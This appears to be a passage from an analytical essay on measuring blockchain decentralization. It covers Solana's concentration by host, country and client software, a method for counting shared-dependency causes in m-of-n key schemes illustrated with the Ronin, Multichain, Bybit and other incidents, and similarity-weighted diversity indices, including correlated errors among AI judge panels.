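The Solana Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, already had a rule against this kind of concentration. It delegates some of its own coins to validators that meet its conditions. From 1 May 2026, these validators had to use an autonomous system and hosting company with less than 25% of all stake, and a data-centre provider with no more than 15%. In August, Teraswitch had 27.34% of all stake, which was above both limits.

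The rule applies only to validators that want the Foundation's coins, and they had apparently complied or stayed away. Crypto Compass Daily, a newsletter, reports that Marinade checked every validator on Teraswitch's system and found no Foundation stake there. The rule failed because other validators could go on using Teraswitch.

The programme has also become too small to have much influence. Ellis (2026) reports in *Solana (SOL) Foundation Cuts Validator Support as SOL Network Matures* that it supplied 44.4% of stake at launch and 5.9% in January 2026. By November it had just over 10 million SOL, a little more than 2% of stake, according to EconoTimes' *Layer33 Asks Solana Foundation to Pause Weekly Validator Exit Batches* (2026). Reducing Teraswitch's share from 27.34% to 25% would have meant moving about 10.2 million SOL, roughly the programme's entire stake.

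The programme also excludes the largest validators, which matter most. Its conditions require a validator to leave once it has more than a million SOL from other sources, though EconoTimes notes that another Foundation page gives the limit as 300,000. InfStones counts 102 validators that stopped voting on 12 August, with an average of about 1.2 million SOL each.

A limit on each host's share of the stake would give only modest protection, even if everyone obeyed it. With a 25% limit, no host could block the network alone, but two together could. A 15% limit would raise the minimum to three.

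Staking pools could do more than the Foundation because they direct more of the stake. InfStones reports that Marinade had placed 36.94% of the stake it allocates on a single autonomous system, which made that stake more concentrated than the network's as a whole. Marinade has promised to review its limits.

### Why validators gather in the same places

Solana's stake is concentrated by location as well as by host. Fidelity's researchers placed about 40% of it in Frankfurt and Amsterdam. In the November figures from validators.solutions, Germany has 35.2%, the Netherlands 18.9% and the United States 13.7%. The German government could therefore block the network if it could order every validator in the country to shut down. In SONDA's March figures, Germany had 32.6%, so the coefficient by country was 2.

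The difference between those two results is within the likely error, so the count by country is best reported as "1 or 2". Trackers infer a machine's location from its internet address, and SONDA's developers started their project because existing tools gave conflicting locations. European Union members together have about 62% of the stake, so a joint order from them would block the network on any of these figures.

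A government may also be able to reach machines abroad through the company that hosts them. Cherry Servers, a Lithuanian company, hosts validators with 14.4% of Solana's stake, but validators located in Lithuania have only 4.7%. Counting by machine location misses this influence, while counting by the host's home country misses the power a local government has over data centres run by foreign companies.

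Speed is one reason validators cluster. Solana validators have a fraction of a second to receive each block and vote on it. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message from Frankfurt takes about 2 milliseconds to reach Amsterdam but at least 45 to reach Tokyo. A validator's block has to reach most of the voting stake quickly, or the other validators may skip it. The best location for a validator therefore depends on where the others' stake is. Each validator that moves to Frankfurt gives the next one a reason to follow, even if Frankfurt had no advantage to begin with.

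The same incentive makes the cluster hard to break up. A validator that leaves on its own gets slower connections, while the whole network shares the gain in resilience. Fidelity's researchers also linked the clustering to Solana's need for fast connections and powerful hardware. ARK Invest and Glassnode estimate that a full Solana node costs about $20,000, compared with $289 for a Bitcoin node. Most people who might run a node at home can't afford the Solana hardware.

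Validators seeking speed can also come to depend on the same network. SONDA reports that validators with 47.2% of Solana's stake connect through DoubleZero, a private fibre network that carries blocks faster than the public internet. These validators use many different hosts, so a count by hosting company misses this shared dependency. If DoubleZero failed, they could presumably return to the public internet, but the case of Teraswitch's customers suggests that few operators have tested such an alternative.

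### What a host can and cannot do

A host can switch off or disconnect a validator's machine, but it cannot cast the validator's vote without the signing key. The Solana Foundation requires members of its programme to control their own software and keys but lets them rent the hardware. If hosts have no access to the keys, Teraswitch and Cherry Servers could together stop blocks from becoming final but could not confirm a false block.

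This protection is weaker in practice because a validator votes many times a minute, so its server normally needs a working copy of its key. Someone with physical access to the server might be able to copy that key. Hosts that stole keys could cast votes as well as block them, and five companies host validators with more than two thirds of the stake. But stealing keys would be much harder than unplugging a machine and would expose the hosts to criminal charges, so for most purposes it makes sense to count hosts against the blocking threshold only.

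A host may be more able to delay a restart than to cause a halt. When Solana stopped in September 2021, validators with 80% of the stake had to take part in the restart, according to Blockworks' *Solana Recovers After 10-hour Outage*. Under such a rule, the absence of validators with a little over 20% of the stake is enough to delay a restart. Teraswitch hosts more than that, so if Solana halted for any reason while Teraswitch was down, the network couldn't restart until Teraswitch recovered or enough of its customers found other machines.

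Solana's defenders can point out that the network passed the test in August without any interruption for users. Solana Compass notes that it had just completed 30 months without a network-wide outage. It also ran normally in October 2025, when a failure at Amazon's cloud service disrupted many other crypto services, because few of its validators used Amazon. FXStreet's *Solana decentralization holds in AWS outage* (2025) praises the network's "diverse setups".

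The Amazon outage is weak evidence that Solana can survive losing a host, because Amazon hosted only 4.5% of its stake in November 2026. The Teraswitch outage is stronger evidence, because it took the largest host almost completely offline and the rest of the network worked as designed. But Solana survived because Teraswitch hosted 27% of the stake, less than the third needed to stop finality, and nobody had enforced that limit. Finality would have stopped if about 16 more validators had gone offline, assuming they were the average size of those affected.

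The second defence is that validators can move. They had to in November 2022, when the German host Hetzner removed Solana validators from its servers. According to Crypto Compass Daily, this affected nearly half of all validator nodes but barely a fifth of the stake, and the network kept running. In August 2026, 102 of 699 validators stopped, but they held 28.83% of the stake. Counting the machines at a host would have overstated the share of stake affected in 2022 and understated it in 2026.

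Validators can move if a host changes its terms or raises its prices, and perhaps if a government gives them notice before acting. But the 33-minute fault was too short for moving to help, and most operators could only wait. There is also little sign that validators moved afterwards. Teraswitch hosted 27.34% of the stake in August and 27.2% in November, and Fidelity's researchers found about 29% on one autonomous system in between. These figures come from different trackers, so small changes mean little, but a large departure would have been visible.

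### When validators run the same program

Faulty software is more dangerous than a faulty host in one respect, because the program has the validator's key and can make the validator sign the wrong thing.

A software bug caused Solana's last major halt, on 6 February 2024. CryptoSlate's *Solana outage was caused by infinite loop bug previously seen on devnet* explains that a transaction using an old type of program made the validator client recompile the same code in an endless loop. Developers had found the bug a week earlier but had released a fix for only one of its triggers. The bug affected version 1.17 of the client but not version 1.16. Validators with 95% of the stake were running 1.17, so almost all of them stalled even though they had different owners and hosts, and blocks did not become final for about five hours.

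Ethereum had a different kind of software failure on 27 August 2021, while it still used mining. Blockworks reports that someone exploited a bug in one of its main clients and caused an unintentional fork, in which different computers follow different versions of the chain. The practical effect was comparatively mild. A fork can be worse than a halt if it lasts, since people on the wrong side may accept payments that later disappear. In a proof-of-stake system that needs two thirds of the votes, the size of the affected group decides which of these dangers arises:

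| Share of stake running the faulty client | If the bug makes it crash | If the bug makes it accept an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Under one third | The others continue | The others continue without it |
| Between one third and two thirds | Nothing becomes final | Neither side can finalize its version |
| Over two thirds | Nothing becomes final | The invalid block can become final |

In the third quarter of 2026, Fidelity's researchers found that 63% of Solana's stake ran versions of the Jito client and 26% ran versions of Harmonic. A crash in Jito could therefore stop the network, but Jito's share is slightly too small to finalize an invalid block alone. Jito is a modified copy of Agave, Solana's main client, and the researchers warned that a fault in shared Agave code could affect several versions at once. Zelcore's *Solana's Validator Set, Nakamoto Coefficient, and the Firedancer Rollout*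 estimated in 2026 that about 95% of stake ran code descended from Agave. A bug in that shared code could therefore produce the worst result in the table, even though no single client has two thirds of the stake.

The remedy is a client with separate code, and the trading firm Jump Crypto wrote Firedancer from scratch to provide one. An earlier hybrid, Frankendancer, used Firedancer's networking code but kept Agave's consensus code, so many faults in Agave could also affect it. The Solana Foundation's current conditions allow Firedancer but not Frankendancer.

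A chain can keep finalizing blocks after any one client crashes only if every client has less than a third of the stake, which takes at least four independent clients. Ethereum has that many, but a crash could still stop finalization if the failed client had a third or more. Zelcore's claim that a bug in a single client can no longer halt the chain once a third of the stake runs an independent client is only partly right. If a little over a third ran Firedancer, validators running Agave could no longer finalize an invalid block alone, but if Agave crashed, the remaining third could not finalize anything either.

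The Foundation makes a new version the minimum for its members 48 hours after validators with a large majority of stake have adopted it. Prompt updates spread security fixes quickly, but they also expose nearly all validators to a new bug at about the same time. In February 2024, the 5% of stake on the older version was unaffected by the bug but far too small to keep the network going.

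## How can shared dependencies be included in the count?

Counting Solana by validator, by host and by country gives three different coefficients. None of them covers a mixed case, such as a failure at one hosting company while a software bug has stopped validators elsewhere. A single count can cover every kind of dependency if it measures the fewest causes needed to compromise the network, instead of the fewest holders. A cause is anything that can capture or silence one or more holders at once, such as the takeover of a hosting company, a software bug, a court order or the bribery of one person.

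*From Concept to Measurement* (2025), a survey of ways to measure blockchains, uses the term "attribution units" for whatever the Nakamoto coefficient counts. Here the units are causes, and the calculation has four steps:

1. List the holders and the share or number of keys that each one has.
2. List everything each holder depends on. Include the holder itself as a cause, because an attacker can always target it directly.
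3. For each cause, record which holders it would affect.
4. Find the smallest set of causes that together affect enough holders to reach the threshold.

A holder counts only once in step 4, even if several of the chosen causes affect it. If the holders share no dependencies, each cause affects only one holder and the result is the ordinary Nakamoto coefficient.

### Nine keyholders and two hosts

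Suppose nine keyholders, A to I, each hold one key. Four keep their keys on servers at host X, two use host Y, and three run their own machines.

| Cause | Keyholders affected | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Host X | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Host Y | E, F | 2 |
| Any one keyholder | That keyholder | 1 |

Assume for now that anyone who captures a host also captures the keys on its servers. Under 5-of-9, acting and blocking each take five keys. Host X provides four, and any cause outside it provides at least one more, so two causes are enough for either. Under 6-of-9, hosts X and Y together provide exactly the six keys needed to act, so two causes are still enough. But blocking now takes only four keys, which host X provides by itself, so one cause is enough.

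If the hosts can only disconnect their customers, they can't help an attacker act, so the attacker must get each key from its holder. The number of causes needed to block stays the same, because a disconnected keyholder can't approve anything.

| Rule | Causes to act, if hosts can use the keys | Causes to act, if hosts can only disconnect | Causes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
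| 6-of-9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 7-of-9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 8-of-9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

If hosts can use the keys, moving from 5-of-9 to 6-of-9 lets one host block alone and leaves the number of causes needed to act at two. But it reduces the pairs an attacker could use to act from six to one. Under 5-of-9, host X can be combined with host Y or with any of the five keyholders outside X, while under 6-of-9 the only pair that can act is X and Y.

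Moving one keyholder off host X would be better. If D gets a separate machine, it takes three causes to act under the 6-of-9 rule and two to block it. In general, no single cause can block an m-of-n rule if none affects more than n − m keyholders, which is three under 6-of-9.

Backups need more care because they can make blocking harder but acting easier. Suppose A keeps a working copy of its key at host Y as well as at host X. Disconnecting X now silences only B, C and D, so blocking a 6-of-9 rule takes two causes instead of one. But an attacker can now get A's key from either host.

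### Finding the smallest set

Adding the largest holders first always gives the right Nakamoto coefficient, but adding the largest causes first can overcount when the causes overlap. In another group of nine under a 6-of-9 rule, A, B, C and D all run the same program. One host serves A, B and E, and a second serves C, D and F. The program affects the most keyholders, so a largest-first search starts with it and then has to add both hosts to include E and F, which makes three causes. But the two hosts affect all six keyholders without the program, so the right answer is two.

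Finding the smallest set of causes is a form of the set cover problem. It is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. Checking every combination always works, but each additional cause doubles the number of combinations, so a hundred causes have about 10³⁰.

A dozen keyholders and eight shared dependencies make 20 causes, and an ordinary computer can check all of their roughly one million combinations in seconds. Only 1,350 of those combinations have three causes or fewer, and a search that starts with the smallest combinations can stop as soon as one reaches the threshold.

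The amount of searching depends more on the number of shared dependencies than on the number of holders. It is enough to try each combination of shared dependencies and make up any shortfall by adding the largest holders that the combination leaves untouched. Eight shared dependencies give 256 combinations, whether there are twelve holders or twelve thousand. If each holder has one host and there are no other shared dependencies, the hosts don't overlap. Adding the largest hosts first is then correct again, which is why the count of Solana's hosts needed no search.

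### Cut sets and adversary structures

Engineers and cryptographers have long used versions of this method. In reliability engineering, a cut set is a group of components that stops a system if they all fail. It is minimal if the system would keep running as long as any one of them still worked. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

Engineers usually list all the minimal cut sets, because the smallest is not always the most likely to occur. In the original nine-holder example under 6-of-9, host X alone is a minimal cut set, and so are host Y, G and H together. Suppose X fails in one year out of 10,000, while Y, G and H each fail in one year out of ten. If the failures are independent, Y, G and H all fail in the same year about once in 1,000 years, so the larger set is ten times as likely to fail as the smaller one. Counting causes, like counting holders, does not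 measure these differences in likelihood.

Cryptographers describe an attacker by an adversary structure, a list of the groups of participants that the attacker might corrupt at the same time. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer worked out which adversary structures it can withstand. When the corrupted parties may cheat in any way and security must be perfect, it is possible if and only if no three groups on the list together include all the participants.

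If the list consists of every group up to a certain size, the condition becomes the rule that fewer than a third of participants may be corrupt. Nine participants can then withstand any two corrupt ones. Designers can do better if they know which participants share a host. Suppose the attacker can corrupt either the four keyholders on host X or any two keyholders. No three of these groups can include all nine keyholders, since they cover at most 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so a suitable protocol can withstand either attack.

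A simple m-of-n rule cannot reflect this knowledge because it gives every key the same weight. One alternative is to give each host's customers a single joint vote. The nine keyholders then form five groups (X's customers, Y's customers, G, H and I), and any three groups can act. If the hosts can use the keys, acting and blocking each take three causes, compared with two under 5-of-9. However, G, H and I could then act against the wishes of the other six keyholders. That may be acceptable for keeping a service online, but it would be hard to defend if the keyholders represent countries or voters.

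### The analysis of Stellar

Stellar, a payment network, groups its participants in a similar way. Each organisation usually runs three machines and counts as agreeing when two of them do. Each machine's operator chooses whose agreement that machine requires, so no single rule applies to the whole network. A quorum is a group of machines that satisfies the requirements of all its members, and it can confirm transactions without any other machines.

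*The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms for finding the weak points of such a network. A blocking set has at least one member in every quorum, so its members can halt the network or censor particular accounts by withholding their agreement. A splitting set contains all the members that two quorums have in common. If those members lie, the two quorums can confirm conflicting transactions.

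When all n machines require agreement from the same number, m, blocking works as it does under an m-of-n rule, and every minimal splitting set has 2m − n members. The same formula applies to keyholders. Another weakness of 5-of-9 is that one dishonest keyholder who signs two contradictory orders can get both approved if the other eight are evenly divided. Under 6-of-9 it takes three dishonest keyholders, but host X has four keys and could do it alone.

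A count of direct effects can be too high if one holder's failure stops others. Florian and colleagues give an example with seven machines. Machine 0 needs agreement from machines 0, 1 and 2. Machine 1 needs any three of machines 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other five each need any five of the seven. If machine 2 fails, machine 0 stops. Machine 1 then has only itself and machine 3, so it stops too. The remaining four machines each need five, so the whole network halts after one failure. If every machine needed any five of the seven, halting the network would take three failures. Step 3 of the method therefore has to include each cause's indirect effects.

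Florian and colleagues also simulated systems whose members choose whom to rely on from their existing relationships. They used maps of the business links between internet networks in 1998 and 2020, and had each network rely on its more important neighbours. Only 15 networks in the 1998 simulation and 36 in the 2020 simulation had any influence on whether the system could be blocked or split. If those networks had all used the same two-thirds rule, blocking would have taken 5 and 12 of them, respectively, but two were enough in the 1998 simulation and one in the 2020 simulation.

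The real Stellar network improved quickly when measured by organisation. Kim, Kwon and Kim (2019), in *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?*, found that the failure of two machines, both run by the Stellar foundation, would stop every other machine. By the end of that year, according to *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019), six organisations ran the 20 machines at the network's core, and agreement required five of the six. Blocking the network then took four machines from as few as two organisations, while splitting it took four machines from four different organisations, a difference that a count of machines would have missed.

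In February 2020, Florian and colleagues counted seven organisations at the network's core. The rules seemed to require about 67% agreement, or five of the seven, so it took three organisations to block agreement. But when they grouped the machines by hosting company in November, one large cloud provider could halt the network alone.

MobileCoin, another payment network of this type, had similar weaknesses. *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System* (2021) merged its machines by organisation, internet provider and country. Microsoft, as a provider, could block or split the network by itself, and the Netherlands could block it. Microsoft could block the network just by disconnecting the machines, but splitting it would require making them send false messages, which depends on the assumption about keys.

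The calculations are practical at this scale. Florian and colleagues listed every minimal set, which takes more work than finding only the smallest. They switched off the shortcuts for machines with identical rules, and the listing took over an hour for more than 23 machines with a single shared rule, or more than 30 arranged like Stellar's.

### Failures of m-of-n control

Ronin, the blockchain where hackers took over five validators in 2022, closely resembled the nine-holder example. It had a bridge, a service that holds coins from one blockchain while people use substitutes for them on another. Withdrawals required signatures from five of nine validators. The game company Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, and Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the company's main game, ran a fifth.

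In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to help with heavy traffic. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain the five signatures needed to act. The count was five by validator, two by organisation and one by cause. Grouping the validators by owner would have missed the problem, because Axie DAO was a separate owner.

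After the theft, Ronin raised the requirement to eight of nine validators. If Sky Mavis kept its four validators but lost its old permission to sign for another, approving a withdrawal would have required Sky Mavis and four others, a count of five. But withdrawals would have stopped if any two validators were absent, so Sky Mavis could have blocked them alone. Ronin had originally set the requirement at five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network, which is a bigger problem under an eight-of-nine rule.

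Ronin blamed the theft on having too few validators, and its *Back to Building* set a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. More validators help only if Sky Mavis can't reach the new ones. With 21 validators and a majority rule, it would take seven causes to reach a majority if the company could reach five signatures, but only one if it could reach eleven. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* attributes the theft to poor governance, which fits the forgotten permission better. However, it also compares Ronin's nine validators with Ethereum's 300,000, even though a few organisations controlled many of those.

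Multichain, another bridge, relied on multi-party computation, in which separate servers jointly produce each signature. According to a customer's lawsuit, its terms promised servers "incapable of one-person control". In May 2023, Chinese police detained the company's chief executive. The Block reports that the servers ran under his personal cloud account and that the people who normally signed transactions lost access. A single cause was therefore enough to block signing, however many servers the formal rule required.

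It is less certain whether one cause was also enough to act. More than $127 million left the bridge in July 2023. The customer, Fantom Foundation, argued that this was possible because Multichain's chief executive had ultimate control of the assets. The Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) notes that Multichain had publicly admitted this. But Multichain did not defend the case, so the court awarded damages without deciding whether the allegations were true. If one account did control all the servers, even flawless cryptography may have offered no protection, because its guarantees hold only if an attacker cannot take over every server.

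In February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, taking $1.46 billion. At least three employees had to approve a transfer from the wallet, according to NCC Group, a security company. The employees all used another company's program, Safe{Wallet}, to see and approve transfers. The attackers altered the program's interface so that it displayed a routine transfer while the employees were approving a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

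The count of causes depended on what investigators found. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices, which would have meant several causes. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that a later forensic review found no sign of a breach in Bybit's own systems, so only one cause remained, the shared interface.

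The Bybit attackers did not need to steal any signer's key, so the list of causes has to include anything that can obtain a false approval. Unlike a host that can only disconnect its customers, the signing interface could be used to act. It probably could not block for long, because the signers could have switched to another program.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers check each transaction with a second program on a separate, secure computer. If the signers compare the results and the two programs have no common weakness, an attacker would have to deceive both programs, which raises the count from one to two.

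In a June 2026 case, the shared dependency was a machine that held copies of keys. Humanity Protocol, a digital-identity project, used wallets with several owners on two blockchains, Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* reports that one developer's machine held backups of three owner keys for each wallet, enough for full control of both. Someone had put them there by accident around the time of a launch a year earlier. A later report from Humanity Protocol describes the Ethereum keys somewhat differently but agrees that all the keys were on one device. Counted by cause, one compromise was therefore enough to control both wallets.

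These four cases show that a rule requiring several approvals can fail from a single cause. They are weaker evidence that the method would have revealed the weaknesses beforehand. All four are known failures, so they don't show how many systems have a similar weakness and survive. Investigators also identified the causes afterwards. An outsider could probably have learned that Bybit's signers shared an interface, but only insiders were likely to know about Multichain's cloud account or Ronin's old permission. Even Humanity Protocol seems not to have known about its backups.

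### Relationships that a list of causes leaves out

Szeląg and colleagues object that decentralization lies in the relationships between holders. This is a strong objection to measures that use only shares, but a weaker one to a count of causes, because steps 2 and 3 record relationships.

Szeląg and colleagues represent a system as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The analyst first chooses an "anchor", the relationship of interest, such as ownership or authority. The method then counts separately how many points a service occupies and how many centres it has relative to that anchor. If the anchor is ownership of the cloud account, Multichain's servers would occupy several points but have a single centre. Szeląg and colleagues propose two scores, Void Tolerance for the effect of points and Imperviousness for the effect of connections.

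They have the advantage of accounting for connections. A list of causes can include a cable or a network route, and the Teraswitch outage showed that it should. But two holders connected by several routes lose contact only if every route fails. A simple table of causes and holders can't show this, so the analyst has to record which combinations of failures matter, as with backups at two hosts.

For an m-of-n rule, counting causes has the advantage of using the actual threshold. A keyholder deciding between 5-of-9 and 6-of-9 needs to know how many causes it takes to reach five or six keys, which a general score for the graph does not show. Both methods require someone to decide which relationships matter, and both need extra information about links that influence a holder without controlling it. For example, a funder who pays for three keyholders' work may sway their decisions, but a table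 with only "affected" and "unaffected" must either treat the three as one or ignore the funder.

### Dependencies missing from the list

Adding a cause to the list can never raise the count, and neither can merging two entities. So if every recorded dependency is real, the result is an upper limit.

How far the count could fall depends on what the list of causes leaves out. If a hidden link lets an attacker capture two listed causes at once, the count falls by at most one, as it does in a merger. Ronin's count by organisation was two, and the forgotten permission was a hidden link that reduced it to one.

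A hidden dependency that many holders share can do much more damage. In August 2026, thieves took bitcoin from people who had used Coldcard devices to create the secret phrases that protect their wallets. Fortune (2026) reports that the devices had stopped using strong randomness for the phrases, so attackers could work out likely phrases on their own computers. The owners had no connection apart from the maker of their devices. If five keyholders had created their keys on affected devices, a list of their employers, hosts and countries could have shown five separate parties, even though a single flaw exposed all their keys.

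Some dependencies are indirect. KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service attacked in 2026, relied on a single verifier to confirm transfers between blockchains, and that verifier relied on outside computers for its data. According to OpenZeppelin, a security company, the attackers took over two of those computers and knocked others offline, which left the verifier with false data. The verifier's developer had recommended using at least two verifiers, but a second one would have raised the count only if it got its data from a different source.

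Nearly all keyholders use the internet and buy processors from a few manufacturers, so including every shared dependency would reduce the count to one for almost any system. A useful list includes only causes that could plausibly capture or silence the holders within the time that matters. A flaw in a processor might qualify if an attacker could exploit it remotely, but a shortage of new processors would not, because it wouldn't affect keys already in use. Choosing which causes to include is a matter of judgement, so a published count should include the list of causes used.

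Past failures suggest some questions to put to every keyholder.

| Question | Case in which it mattered |
|---|---|
| Who else has permission to sign for you? | Ronin |
| Whose account does your server run under? | Multichain |
| Which program shows you what you are approving? | Bybit |
| Who has copies of your key, and where? | Humanity Protocol |
| Which device or program generated your key? | Coldcard |
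| Where do you get the information you check? | KelpDAO |

Some keyholders won't know the answers or will refuse to give them. The analyst can then calculate the count twice, once treating every unknown dependency as separate and once assuming the worst plausible sharing. In the nine-holder example, suppose that G, H and I decline to name their hosts. If they use separate machines, at least two causes are needed to reach either the 5-of-9 or the 6-of-9 threshold. If all three use host X, that host has seven keys and can reach either threshold alone. The analyst should report the count as "1 or 2" until they answer.

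## Can an effective number allow for holders who tend to act together?

An effective number can account for links of varying strength between keyholders, such as similar training, shared funding or a record of voting the same way. A count of causes has to treat keyholders who share a funder as either fully linked or separate.

### Adding similarity to the formula

Ecologists have the same difficulty with species. Most diversity indices give six species of barnacle the same score as six dramatically different species in the same proportions. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, correct for this by giving every pair of species a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). Applied to holders, their order-2 measure is

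D₂ = 1 / (sum of pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ over all i and j),

where pᵢ is the share of holder i and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of holders i and j. Each holder has a similarity of 1 with itself. The sum is the average similarity between the owners of two randomly chosen votes. If different holders have nothing in common, it is simply the HHI, and the result is the ordinary order-2 Hill number.

The eight holders from earlier sections have an HHI of 0.18 and an order-2 number of 5.6. If the two largest, with 30% and 20%, have a similarity of 0.5, this adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.06, to the sum and lowers the effective number to about 4.2. A similarity of 1 would add twice as much, 0.12, and lower the effective number to 3.3, the same result as if the two holders merged.

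Two accounts with a similarity of 1 count as one, so splitting holdings between them doesn't change the score, as long as the analyst knows that they belong together.

Accounting for similarity can change which of two systems looks more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold use counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and the understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. If similarity is ignored, the order-2 effective numbers are 3.7 for the canopy and 3.2 for the understorey. But most of the canopy's butterflies belong to three species of one genus. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the numbers become 2.4 and 2.8, so the understorey is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold say they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but any similarity above about 0.2 reverses the order.

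They also accept that no single way of measuring similarity is right, because the choice depends on which characteristics matter. For keyholders, that depends on the threat. Two keyholders in the same country may be very similar as targets for a court order but have nothing in common as targets for a software attack, so each threat needs its own table of similarities.

### Equal holders with equal links

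Suppose n holders each have a share of 1/n, and every pair has the same similarity, r. The sum then has n terms for holders paired with themselves, each worth 1/n², and n(n − 1) terms for different holders, each worth r/n². The total is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so

D₂ = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With nine holders and r = 0.3, the effective number is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so adding holders with the same similarity can't raise it above about 3.3.

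| Holders | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Survey statisticians use a formula of the same form. Members of one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing another of them adds less information than interviewing someone from a different household. When every pair of answers has a correlation of r, the average of n answers is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, a number called the effective sample size. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied the same effect in sources of advice and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low".

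The meaning of r differs between the two formulas, although they look identical. Independent voters have a correlation of zero, but they still agree some of the time. Two people who vote by tossing coins agree half the time, and using that rate as r would count nine coin-tossers as 1.8 voters, even though they are independent. Similarities based on voting records therefore have to exclude the agreement expected by chance.

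Some of the best measurements of r come from panels of AI models that grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five models, each with two styles of prompt, on choosing the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels.

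| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Limit with more judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| SynthAVE | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using different developers didn't help much. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers, so a count of separate companies would have missed the strongest correlations.

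The limit of 1/r applies only if new members are as similar to the existing members as those are to each other. Hossain and colleagues also tested six leading models with an average correlation of 0.44, which implies a limit of about 2.3. Adding five weaker models, whose errors were quite different, raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. A higher effective number means more independence, but not necessarily better decisions. A panel of three leading models, with an effective number of 1.4, was right more often than all eleven together (93.3% against 91.5%).

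### The same average with different control

Suppose nine keyholders have one key each, and five of them always act as a bloc while the other four are independent. The bloc contributes 25 terms of 1/81 to the sum, and the other four contribute one each. The total is 29/81, so the order-2 number is 81/29, or about 2.8.

Ten of the 36 pairs in this group are fully linked, which gives an average similarity of about 0.28. In a second, otherwise identical group, every pair has a similarity of 0.28, and the order-2 number is again 2.8. Under a 5-of-9 rule, however, the bloc in the first group certainly controls the system alone, while the second group's score gives no evidence that any five holders would act together.

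The difference in risk can be large. Suppose each keyholder has a one-in-ten chance of approving a corrupt order, and treat the similarities as correlations between their decisions. The average correlation is 0.28 in all but the first row of this table.

| How the nine keyholders are linked | Order-2 number | Chance that at least five approve |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 9 | 0.09% |
| All nine make one joint decision 28% of the time, and otherwise decide alone | 2.8 | 2.8% |
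| Each separately follows the same adviser 53% of the time, and otherwise decides alone | 2.8 | 6.8% |
| Five always act as a bloc | 2.8 | 10% |

Leinster and Cobbold warn against relying on a single index and recommend calculating the effective number at every order, which does reveal the bloc. At order infinity, their measure is one divided by the largest "ordinariness", a holder's average similarity to the owner of a randomly chosen vote. Each member of the bloc has an ordinariness of 5/9, so the effective number is 1.8, whereas it stays at 2.8 when the links are spread evenly.

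A low result at order infinity can occur without a bloc. Nine holders with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair also score 1.8. No order can distinguish the joint decisions from the shared adviser in the table, because every pair of keyholders has the same correlation in both cases. The formula uses only pairwise similarities, so it cannot measure whether five holders act together, which determines control under a 5-of-9 rule.

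Hossain and colleagues found in practice that when errors were concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges, the average correlation measured across the panel could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. Judged by that average alone, the panel would have seemed to be growing more independent.

### Voting-bloc entropy

An alternative to averaging the links is to use them to find blocs and then measure how power is divided among the blocs. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) developed this method for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members hold tokens and vote on proposals that a blockchain program carries out.

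The definition uses a clustering rule to group members whose interests are aligned across a set of votes, then an entropy formula to measure how evenly the tokens are spread over the groups. A member's interests are how much they stand to gain or lose from each outcome. If every member is in a separate group, the measure equals the ordinary entropy of token holdings.

Fábrega and colleagues mostly use min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the largest bloc's share. Raising 2 to the min-entropy gives one divided by the largest share, which is the order-infinity effective number of blocs. A min-entropy of 1 means that the largest bloc has half of the tokens.

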